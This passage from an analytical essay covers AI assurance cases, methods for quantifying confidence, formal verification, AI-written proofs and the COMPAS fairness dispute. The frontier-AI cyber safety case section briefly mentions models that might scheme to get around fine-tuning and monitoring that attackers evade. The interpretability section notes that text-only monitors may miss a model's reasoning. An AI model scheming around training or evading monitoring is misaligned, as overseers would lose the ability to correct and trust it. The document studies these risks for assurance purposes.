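These labels come from Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE). In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claims would be goals, the argument a strategy and the evidence solutions, according to Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. A GSN diagram could otherwise use the same words as the CAE one.

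A more important difference is that GSN doesn't officially let the author expand the justification box for a step into its own argument, as Hafver and colleagues point out. The version of CAE they use allows this through a side-claim, a claim about why the step is valid. Here the side-claim would be "dermatologists do no better in person than from photographs".

That side-claim is probably the weakest part of the case. In person, a dermatologist can feel the mole and compare it with others on the patient's skin. Hafver and colleagues find the same gap in their example, a tool that detects cracks in photographs of structures. Even strong evidence that the tool matches human experts on test images would leave the top claim uncertain, because the experts might find more cracks during a physical inspection.

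### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter way to write such cases in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It treats the informal argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof. Each step should be written so that if its subclaims and side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true. Graydon's warning that anyone can make an argument deductive by assuming enough applies here too. As a safeguard, each side-claim needs its own support, and reviewers are supposed to challenge it.

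Evidence enters in two stages. First comes a claim about what somebody measured, such as "the classifier missed 6 of the 200 melanomas in the test". Then comes a claim about what this means, such as "it is no worse than a dermatologist on photographs like these". To decide whether the evidence is good enough for the second claim, assessors can compare how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure is

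log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C the claim. Suppose a good classifier would pass the clinic's test with probability 0.95, but a bad one would pass with probability 0.90. A reviewer who was 90 per cent confident beforehand should then be about 90.5 per cent confident after a pass. The final figure looks respectable, but the test contributed almost nothing to it.

The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. To get there, the team and its critics look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds, which could look like this at the clinic:

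- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim directly. For example, another clinic reports that the classifier missed many melanomas.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the laboratory mixed up some of the biopsy results.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. For example, the test result is correct, but dermatologists do better in person.

Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The clinic might refute the undercutting defeater with a study in which dermatologists examine the same patients in person and from photographs. If the study confirms the doubt, the developer has to improve the classifier or weaken the top claim.

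Some doubts always remain, and the team has to show that they pose little risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat a doubt as residual only if its risk is below a set threshold. Even then, the number of doubts can matter. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable, but a hundred would not.

Developers who write their own safety case want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that critics search for defeaters with the opposite aim. They suggest starting with colleagues outside the team, followed by people outside the company. They mention a missile defence system in which an external review uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), an engineer recalls that the first deliberate search for doubts found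 about 25 problems that the team's earlier safety cases had missed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. Both examples are anecdotes, but they describe faults in real systems.

The method has no clear stopping point, however, because a team that has answered every known doubt can't tell whether others exist. Researchers also disagree about how answering a doubt should affect confidence. Some say it should only restore the confidence people had before anyone raised the doubt, and others say it should raise confidence above that level.

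### Why "trustworthy" usually needs an argument

A hospital that calls the mole classifier trustworthy probably means that it misses few melanomas, works as well on dark skin as on light skin, and keeps patients' photographs private. The developer might measure the first two properties and prove part of the third, for example that no photograph can leave the hospital's network. A formula can combine the proof with the two measurements only if somebody first decides how much privacy would make up for a missed melanoma. An assurance case can put all three properties under one top claim and leave that decision to the reviewers, who can at least see that they are making it.

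Trustworthiness also depends on what people rely on a system for. If nurses assume the classifier detects every kind of skin cancer, they may send home patients who need treatment, even though the test report on melanoma is accurate. A case for trustworthiness therefore needs claims about the users as well as the classifier.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to define precisely how trust relates to trustworthiness. The variables in their definitions are a person, an AI model and a "contract", which is whatever the person expects the model to do. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk of being wrong. The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's ability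 to keep the contract could change the person's trust.

These definitions distinguish trust from trustworthiness, and they suggest an experiment. Researchers could have doctors work through old cases with the real classifier and then with a worse one, without telling them which is which. If the doctors follow both equally often, their trust is unwarranted. But the definitions don't specify what the contract should contain. People again have to argue about whether it should cover rare cancers or equal accuracy for every skin tone.

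### Twelve ways to put a number on an argument

A reviewer who accepts the clinic's case may still want to know how confident to be in it. Graydon and Holloway found twelve techniques for calculating this confidence, described in fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another. Six use related theories that distinguish disbelief from lack of evidence, and one uses weighted averages. In all of them, an analyst rates the evidence, then applies a set of rules to calculate confidence in the top claim from those ratings.

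Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example and then to find a variant with an absurd result. They reproduced ten examples and found counterexamples to nine of the ten techniques. The remaining two papers had no worked example that they could replicate. (Diemert and colleagues describe these attempts as having had "minimal success", which doesn't fit the ten reproductions.)

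In six of the techniques, good evidence for one claim could hide bad or missing evidence for another. Graydon and Holloway demonstrate this with a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, which gives each piece of evidence three ratings that add up to 1: sufficient, insufficient and uncertain. They apply it to an argument that a system deals adequately with all 21 of its identified hazards.

1. For each of the first 20 hazards, a formal proof shows that the design has eliminated it. The analyst rates each proof 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain.
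2. Hazard 21 is supposed to be very rare. A fault tree analysis (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and test results (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) support this. The technique's rule for independent evidence gives a combined sufficiency of (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.66 / 0.81 ≈ 0.815.
3. The sufficiency of the top claim is the average over the hazards: (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801.
4. Now suppose that someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it should. Its sufficiency falls to 0.05 and its insufficiency rises to 0.9.
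5. The average becomes (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765.

Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency. The uncertainty here is only 0.096, so the argument passes even though nobody has shown that the system is safe from hazard 20.

Three techniques, including this one, were also sensitive to how the analyst counts hazards. If the analyst describes the first 19 hazards as one broad hazard, the system and the evidence stay the same, but the average now has three terms: (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555. Graydon and Holloway give 0.079 and conclude that the technique would now reject the argument, but they seem to have divided by 21 instead of 3. With the correct divisor, the uncertainty is about 0.075 and the argument still passes. Their broader point holds, because describing the same hazards differently lowered the score from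 0.765 to 0.555.

Other counterexamples involve no arithmetic. One technique scores a hazard log partly on whether the person who checked it was independent and whether there is information on the staff's competence, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could get top marks. Another technique gave the same result for a system whose frequent failures are trivial and one whose frequent failures are catastrophic.

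A counterexample doesn't prove that a technique is usually wrong. But only two of the twelve techniques had any empirical support, and it was weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated argument steps. The technique's results differed from the students' ratings about as much as a student's two ratings of the same step differed from each other. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students to set the technique's parameters. The support for the other technique was that 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway doubt that the experts could have known this.

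### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend a very cautious calculation for Assurance 2.0. It adds up the doubts about the subclaims, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. If ten subclaims each have confidence 0.99, their doubts add up to 0.10, so the confidence that all ten are true is at least 0.90. This Fréchet bound holds however the subclaims depend on one another. If they are independent, the confidence is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which is only about 0.004 above the bound.

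It costs more in a large case. With a hundred subclaims at 0.99, the bound is zero, and even the calculation for independent subclaims gives only 0.37. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims support the claim above them. They illustrate it with three subclaims that have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Formula | Result |
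|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may depend on one another in any way | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | product, with 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third, given the earlier ones | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | average, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
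| One covers everything that the others cover | the highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Each addresses the same risk in an independent way | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three ratings can therefore give anything from 0.55 to 0.997. Changing a subclaim's rating from 0.85 to 0.9 could affect the result less than choosing a different row. The choice of row is a judgement that the team has to defend in a side-claim.

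Bloomfield and Rushby revised the paper in March 2026 and maintain that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. This is easiest to check for a counterexample about whether a list of hazards is complete. In a technique by Zhao and colleagues, cutting confidence that the list is complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. The new method treats completeness as a side-claim and multiplies confidence in the other subclaims by confidence in it. If confidence in the other subclaims is 90 per cent, the same cut correctly lowers the result from 89.9 to 0.09 per cent.

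The 21 hazards are a harder test. Each hazard is a separate part of the risk, so the new method also takes an average. I combined the two kinds of evidence for hazard 21 using the formula in the last row of the table. With equal weights, the faulty proof then lowers the result from 0.80 to 0.77, which exposes the fault hardly better than Ayoub's arithmetic does.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their calculation isn't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have judged every subclaim true, and that a subclaim rated at 0.05 would never pass. That is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but it relies on the reviewers, not the calculation, to catch the weak subclaim. Reviewers who know that the proof is faulty don't need the number, while those who don't know will rate the proof at 0.8 as before, and the result will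 be 0.80. If they consider it just good enough and rate it at 0.6, the result is 0.79. An executive who sees only that final figure would miss the 0.6, which someone reading all 21 ratings would notice.

The average is insensitive because it measures how much of the total risk the evidence covers. The top claim is that the system deals with every hazard, so its probability can't be higher than that of the weakest claim about a single hazard, which is 0.05. The old bound would have caught the faulty proof, but it would also have given zero for the sound version of the argument, since twenty doubts of 0.2 add up to 4.

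Bloomfield and Rushby consider the objection about counting hazards contrived. In their version, an argument has two subclaims at 0.95 and 0.50, which average 0.725. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 0.95 raises the average to 0.909. They answer that real arguments divide naturally, and that evidence split into ten parts would support each part less strongly. Their weighted formula is a better answer. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten parts each cover a twentieth, and the result stays at 0.725. The objection then applies only to teams that weight every subclaim equally.

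So the claim is largely right about the procedure but only partly right about the arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby don't present the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as a controlled experiment or a comparison of confidence ratings with later accidents. They also rely less on their numbers than many earlier proposals did. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), they had already argued that no single measurement can capture confidence. They now recommend the calculation mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering.

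Other researchers are still developing the techniques that separate disbelief from lack of evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them, subjective logic, to calculate confidence in GSN arguments.

### What practitioners prefer

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, mostly in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. All 19 had used reviews by colleagues or independent experts to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

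Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. The other five had no opinion or gave an unclear answer. The critics gave several reasons:

- Nobody knows whether the methods produce trustworthy results, and managers may believe a figure because it looks scientific. As one participant put it, "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number".
- A case contains too much detail to compress into a few figures.
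- Engineers may understand their own processes well and still be unable to turn that understanding into reliable ratings.
- A regulator who hears "86 per cent confident" will ask for proof of the 86.

Participants also had trouble deciding what to do with a result. If a calculation gives 0.82, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to release the system, and whether raising it to 0.87 would matter. The amount of work can also be daunting. Some techniques need four ratings for each piece of evidence and three for each claim above it, and an industrial case may have around 500 elements.

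The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts give more useful answers when they can react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one.

These opinions explain why the techniques are rare in practice, but they are weak evidence about accuracy. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and none of the 13 critics reported using a quantitative method on a real system. The participants also criticised qualitative methods, and one thought the profession puts too much faith in peer review.

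Hafver and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no numbers. Every claim is true, false or uncertain, and it counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, unambiguous, and from a trusted source and method. If the side-claim of a step isn't true, the claim above it is uncertain, however good the other evidence is. In the clinic's case, the doubt about photographs would make the top claim uncertain, regardless of any further testing on photographs. The drawback is that trivial and serious gaps get the same label. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

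### A safety case for cyber misuse

Barrett and colleagues tried to combine argument and numbers for a frontier AI system. They started from a template by Goemans and colleagues with the top claim that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template uses an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm. This works only while the system lacks that capability, and Barrett and colleagues expect more capable models to need other arguments, such as that safeguards keep a dangerous model under control.

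They worked out one part in detail, the claim that the company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The company updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- It takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The times add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends, so the argument needs a side-claim that this happens. The qualitative work then exposed more serious problems. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited weaknesses unnoticed for long periods. Even if the company has tested its emergency procedure successfully, it may also hesitate under pressure to shut down a profitable product.

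Barrett and colleagues next assigned illustrative probabilities, such as 0.6 for the monitoring evidence. Adding up the doubts gave a confidence of zero, and multiplying the probabilities gave about 0.2. To reach 0.95, each of the seven ratings in this small fragment would have to be about 0.993, and a full safety case has many more parts. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such ratings for claims about how people will behave in future. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method doesn't help here, because each subclaim builds on the one before. Multiplication is therefore the correct rule, and it gives about 0.22.

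To get the ratings, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight doubts about the safety case was justified. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, and the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19 per cent.

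The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, and they count this consistency as an advantage over human experts. But Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a technique that always reports "medium confidence" is also perfectly repeatable. Fifty copies of one model also have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. Success on general forecasting questions doesn't show that the panel can judge doubts about a safety case, where nobody has a list of correct answers.

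Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are hard to obtain but that trying to obtain them improves the argument. They also found a difficulty that more careful estimates would not remove. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test a system for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, Assurance 2.0 requires the team to assess the resulting risk, which means estimating the harm from these unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could withstand such an attack and recover, but they don't develop that argument.

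## Why few papers give a formal description

Batarseh and colleagues report a shortage of formal methods in four areas of AI assurance but don't explain it. Even the size of the shortage is uncertain, since they scored almost three quarters of all the works as having a formal description. The later reviews are better evidence of a shortage, since many of the papers they covered included no verification, validation or error estimates.

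There are at least five plausible explanations. Perhaps nobody can yet state the property that the method is meant to assure, or nobody has a usable model of the system. Proofs may take too much skill and money. Journals and conferences may not reward formal descriptions, or the method may be a process that equations don't describe well. All of these can be true at once, but they have different testable consequences. Researchers can now start testing whether the skill and money needed for proofs are the obstacle, because AI systems can write proofs cheaply.

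### Properties nobody can state yet

"The car never collides with anything" is fairly easy to formalise. The distance between the car and every object must be greater than zero at every moment. Someone still has to define "object", but two engineers would probably write much the same formula.

"The chatbot is not deceptive" is hard to state formally. A rule against false statements would forbid honest mistakes but allow misleading truths, such as telling a shopper that no customer has ever returned a product when nobody has bought it yet. A better definition of deception is trying to make the user believe something the chatbot does not believe. To prove anything about deception in this sense, researchers would need formal definitions of "trying" and "believe" for a neural network, and they have not agreed on any.

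Researchers have plenty of formulas for "fair in context", and which one is appropriate depends on the context. Equal approval rates for men and women may be a sensible requirement for a bank, but it would be absurd for a breast cancer screening programme to invite both at equal rates.

If this is the main explanation, formal descriptions should be common for collisions and rare for deception or accountability, however skilled the researchers are. McCormack and Bendechache's review only partly supports this prediction. They found little that was quantifiable for accountability, but they found more formulas for fairness than for any other principle, even though people constantly argue about fairness. A team can choose one version of a disputed property and measure it exactly.

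An exact specification can still be the wrong one. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who helped create the specification language VDM. Jones wrote that the most anyone can prove is that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that whether the specification describes something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) builds this limit into a framework for engineering work that involves AI. Tan separates the gap between a requirement and its formalisation from the gap between the formalisation and the program that checks it. A proof can sometimes close the second gap. But if the requirement is in ordinary language, no computation can decide whether the formalisation is faithful to it. The regulation may be ambiguous, someone may have copied a threshold wrongly, or the formula may leave out the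 load at which a criterion applies. An authorised person therefore has to accept the formalisation, and Tan stresses that their approval doesn't prove it right. The first gap may disappear if the requirement was formal from the start, as with an official data schema.

Tan's case study is a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote a program that defined the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable. But for some of the written criteria, there wasn't enough evidence that a finer calculation grid would give the same stresses, so the framework referred those criteria to an engineer to decide.

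### Systems nobody can model

A proof about a system's behaviour also needs a model of the system. A neural network is already an exact mathematical function, but researchers lack a description of it that is short enough to reason with. If this is the obstacle, they should be able to prove things about small networks but not about large language models. This is roughly the case, since GPT-3 was already more than a thousand times larger than the biggest network in the verification competition.

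Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how networks compute their answers. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

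These decisions don't show that a complete account is impossible, because a team might put aside even a feasible long-term project for more urgent work. Urgency is one of the reasons Lindsey gives. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses two posts in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. When Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons also seemed to have a single role. testingthewaters doesn't know whether the techniques would work on the leading companies' models, whose architectures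 are secret. Even if they do, a proof needs a limit on what the model does with any particular input, and a small rise in average error doesn't provide one.

AI agents are harder still to model. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes an agent as a changing arrangement of a model, tools, data, authority and human oversight. Its behaviour depends partly on the documents it retrieves and on earlier interactions, so a full account of the neural network would still leave out much of the system. Dykstra considers partial understanding permanent and proposes that organisations record what they have assumed, what evidence they have and who is responsible.

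The lack of a model explains why papers lack proofs better than it explains why they lack measurements. A team can randomly sample an agent's actions and report an error rate with a confidence interval without understanding the agent. It can also prove things about the agent's surroundings, such as a limit on how much data can leave the network.

### Skills, tools and cost

If formal work is rare because it is laborious, it should be most common where there are trained people and good tools, and it should spread as it takes less labour. Two surveys from before AI could write useful proofs show what specialists thought the obstacles were.

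*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) reports 216 responses to an online questionnaire, collected between August 2017 and March 2019. Of the respondents, 72 per cent had used formal methods in an academic setting and 50 per cent in practice. They rated scalability as the toughest challenge, followed by skills and education, and seemed to find formal methods useful but hard to use. More experienced respondents were more likely to call scalability a tough challenge, which suggests that training alone would not solve the problem.

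Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked 130 experts what limits wider adoption in industry. The experts could choose several answers, including these:

| Limiting factor | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are not properly integrated in the industrial design cycle | 66.9% |
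| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Formal methods address only a small part of all problems | 36.9% |
| They are too costly, with no perceived immediate added value | 26.9% |
| They focus on the wrong problems | 7.7% |

Only about a quarter chose cost, but this understates its role, because training and better tools also cost money. A smaller, informal survey of the American aerospace industry, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, questioned 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing and NASA. Education and tools were again among the top three barriers, along with the industrial environment (contracts and schedules, for example).

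The surveys agree well, but the two larger ones mostly reached people who already knew formal methods, and such people are unlikely to think the methods address the wrong problems. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that only 1 to 2 per cent of those they reached responded. The questions were also about engineering practice, not how researchers describe assurance methods in papers. AI rarely came up, though one of Garavel's experts remarked that formal methods for it "hardly exist".

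### Publication habits

Researchers may also leave out formal details because nobody rewards them for including any. A short conference paper has little room for a full specification, and reviewers may care more about a gain on a benchmark. If so, researchers would probably omit even details that take almost no effort to include.

Many papers omit formal descriptions that would be easy to give, as benchmarks without uncertainty estimates show. Suppose one model answers 81 per cent of 200 questions correctly and another answers 79 per cent. If the scores are independent, the formula from the loan example gives a 95 per cent interval from about −6 to 10 points for the two-point gain. The calculation takes one line and needs no model of the network, so the difficulty of proofs can't explain why papers leave it out. Habit is a more likely cause. Incentives may also contribute, because the interval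 makes the gain look much less impressive, and some researchers may lack training in statistics.

The evidence about incentives is indirect. In Garavel and colleagues' survey, 60.8 per cent of the experts agreed that most academic researchers in formal methods care too much about novelty and too little about consolidating existing results. Respondents repeatedly complained in the comments that universities reward publications and give little credit for building and maintaining tools. These are opinions about a neighbouring field, and the survey question wasn't about page limits or benchmark gains. A more direct test would be to compare papers on the same topic before and after a conference made error estimates compulsory.

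### Methods that are processes

Some assurance methods consist mainly of people asking questions. An auditor may interview a bank's staff, read the minutes of its meetings and choose each new question based on the last answer. A company may consult disabled customers about a system before deciding what the system should do. If equations don't suit such work, audits and consultations should lack formal descriptions even when skilled mathematicians carry them out, and should still lack them if proofs become easier to produce.

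The 2021 scores are too erratic to settle this. McCormack and Bendechache found mostly questionnaires and checklists for transparency, which fits the prediction but also fits the idea that nobody can state the property. The two are hard to separate in practice, because people often hold a consultation to find out what to require.

Parts of a process can certainly be formal. Tan's framework includes a category for work that depends on human judgement. When an AI system has drafted a document, the rule for releasing it is, in effect,

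released(document) ⇒ an authorised person has accepted the document.

The organisation also has to record who accepted the document, what evidence they consulted, why they accepted it and which parts came from AI. Anyone with access to the records can check whether the organisation followed the rule. An auditor could specify just as exactly how many loan files to read and how to select them.

However, Tan states that this guarantee is procedural and doesn't cover how likely the accepted document is to be correct. People may accept a bad draft because they trust the machine too much, and Tan cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that both experts and novices are prone to this. A process can therefore have a formal description, but the description covers the steps and not the quality of the judgement.

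### AI-written proofs as a test of the cost explanation

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to experts having had to write the proofs by hand. AI has now made proofs much easier to produce, so we can partly test whether the same explanation holds for AI assurance. If it does, many more formal descriptions should appear. If they stay rare, that would be evidence that the real obstacles are properties nobody can state, systems nobody can model, and methods that are processes.

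*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the AI system Seed-Prover had proved 78.1 per cent of a collection of past olympiad problems. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a geometry program, Seed-Prover also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

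Nobody has to read a Lean proof to trust it, but someone has to check that the theorem stated in Lean matches the original problem. This is manageable for an olympiad problem, which is short and has an exact meaning. Teams that assess AI systems rarely start with a problem that clear.

Software is a closer comparison. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the proof checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many of the proof steps automatically, which may explain much of the difference. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

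By 2026, agents were working on whole systems. *Vero* (2026) tests whether they can build entire verified code repositories. It reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, met 87.3 per cent of the specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs. An agent with that success rate could still leave most repositories unfinished. If success on each specification were independent, it would complete a repository with 20 specifications only about 7 per cent of the time. The agents that did finish built up libraries of reusable intermediate results and wrote about twice as much proof text as those that didn't.

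*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how many Claude agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. They produced 1.6 million lines in the proof language Rocq, formerly called Coq. Most of these lines are proofs, which people don't need to read as long as Rocq accepts them and they establish the intended final theorem. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) finds agents "unexpectedly good" at the languages for which experts had long been scarce. This finding is relevant to the older surveys, which listed lack of training among the main obstacles.

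### The specification becomes the bottleneck

When proofs are easy to produce, mistakes in specifications matter more. Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the agent can prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

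Bursuc and colleagues found such gaps when they inspected a random sample of translated specifications, a handful of which allowed trivial solutions. In some cases an AI system had lost information in translation, and in others the human authors had failed to capture their own description.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, discuss a larger example. A system called OSS-Verify had agents write proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, and it uncovered hundreds of bugs. It used fuzz harnesses as specifications. These are small programs that feed a library varied inputs to try to make it crash. One harness opens a connection to some data, reads once and closes it. A proof based on this harness covers only that sequence of calls, not what happens if a program reads twice or reads after closing the connection. Users may still see the label "verified" and assume that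 the whole library is safe. Lim and colleagues conclude that deciding what to prove has replaced proving it as the bottleneck.

Others who build such systems have reached similar conclusions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and verified, says the largest remaining risk is a specification that doesn't match its official standard. Standard test data, checks that the software worked with other programs, and human reviewers caught errors that the proofs had missed. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes people reviewing a 25-line specification instead of all the code. This leaves them far less to read, but a mistake in one line can undermine the entire proof.

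Tan gives a formula for how much this matters. Suppose a perfectly sound checker accepts some AI-made designs, and people handle the rejected ones as well as they did before. Among the accepted cases, let q be the share in which the old process would have failed the real requirement, and γ the share in which the AI's design meets the specification but fails the real requirement. The overall success rate then changes by

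P(accepted) × (q − γ).

Rejected cases don't affect the total because nothing changes for them. If the checker accepts 80 per cent of designs, with q = 0.03 and γ = 0.05, the change is 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.016. The new process would get 1.6 more cases in every hundred wrong, although every proof in it is correct. Tan warns that γ may be difficult or impossible to estimate exactly.

AI can also help write specifications. *Specula* (2026) uses agents to produce formal specifications of system software, and *SpecAgent* (2026) does this for C programs and reports more complete specifications. An agent that works from existing code, though, may include the code's bugs in the specification. An agent that starts from people's requirements avoids this problem but has to interpret ordinary language. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*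 (2026) presents a pipeline that splits a document into single requirements, sets aside those that a formal model can't check, and translates the rest. The pipeline worked well in three scenarios with computer-controlled machines. The requirements it sets aside still need some other form of assurance, and for a chatbot they might include most of the important ones.

Researchers now study the accuracy of such translations as a separate problem, for instance in *claimcheck* (2026) and *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026). *The Prover Is the Judge* suggests having several agents work independently from the same standard and comparing the results. But the agents could misread the standard in the same way. Tan cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

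### What the test shows so far

The explanation that formal work takes too much effort has held up well for ordinary software. Once agents could write proofs, verified code began to appear on a scale that would previously have taken experts years. Several of the teams then found that the specification was the next obstacle. This finding is mostly the judgement of people who build these tools, but they have seen the problem first-hand.

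The new proofs are about operating systems, libraries and other conventional programs, whose code people can read and whose intended behaviour they can often look up in a standard. Whether easier proofs help AI assurance has barely been tested. They should help first where a team already has both a specification and a model, as with the robustness of small networks or the software that limits what an agent can do. They don't supply a definition of deception or replace a consultation. The reviews that counted formal descriptions cover papers from 2025 at the latest, so it is too early to say whether such descriptions are still rare now that proofs are easier to produce.

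The explanation that nobody can state the property to be proved has gained the most support. Specifications have turned out to be a serious problem even for libraries that open and read files, and "not deceptive" is far harder to specify. The lack of error estimates on benchmarks is a separate problem. These estimates have always been easy to produce, so easier proofs are unlikely to make them more common, but a rule from conference organisers might.

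## What formalisation adds and where it misleads

Whether a shortage of formal descriptions matters depends on what they add. Supporters claim that exact definitions make a method clearer and easier to repeat, reveal conflicts between goals, and help people find errors. Sceptics reply that formalisation often replaces the question people care about with one that mathematics can handle, and that people then trust the answer more than they should. There is good evidence for some of these claims and almost none for others.

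### Checking both sides of the COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS, the risk scores used in American courts, is a useful test of clarity and repeatability. Both sides stated their measures exactly, and ProPublica, the news organisation that criticised the scores, published its data. This allowed Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, to redo the analysis for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

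She found that both sides had their figures right. A given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants, but false alarms were much more common for Black defendants, as ProPublica had reported. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and suggested 7. Chouldechova could check that threshold too, and a large imbalance remained.

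If one side had written only that the scores were biased and the other that they treated everyone alike, no outsider could have checked either claim. Exact definitions settled the factual part of the dispute within about a year, but not which measure the courts should care about.

### The equation behind the dispute

Chouldechova's main result explains why both sides could be right. It connects four quantities, each measured within one group of defendants:

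- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend.
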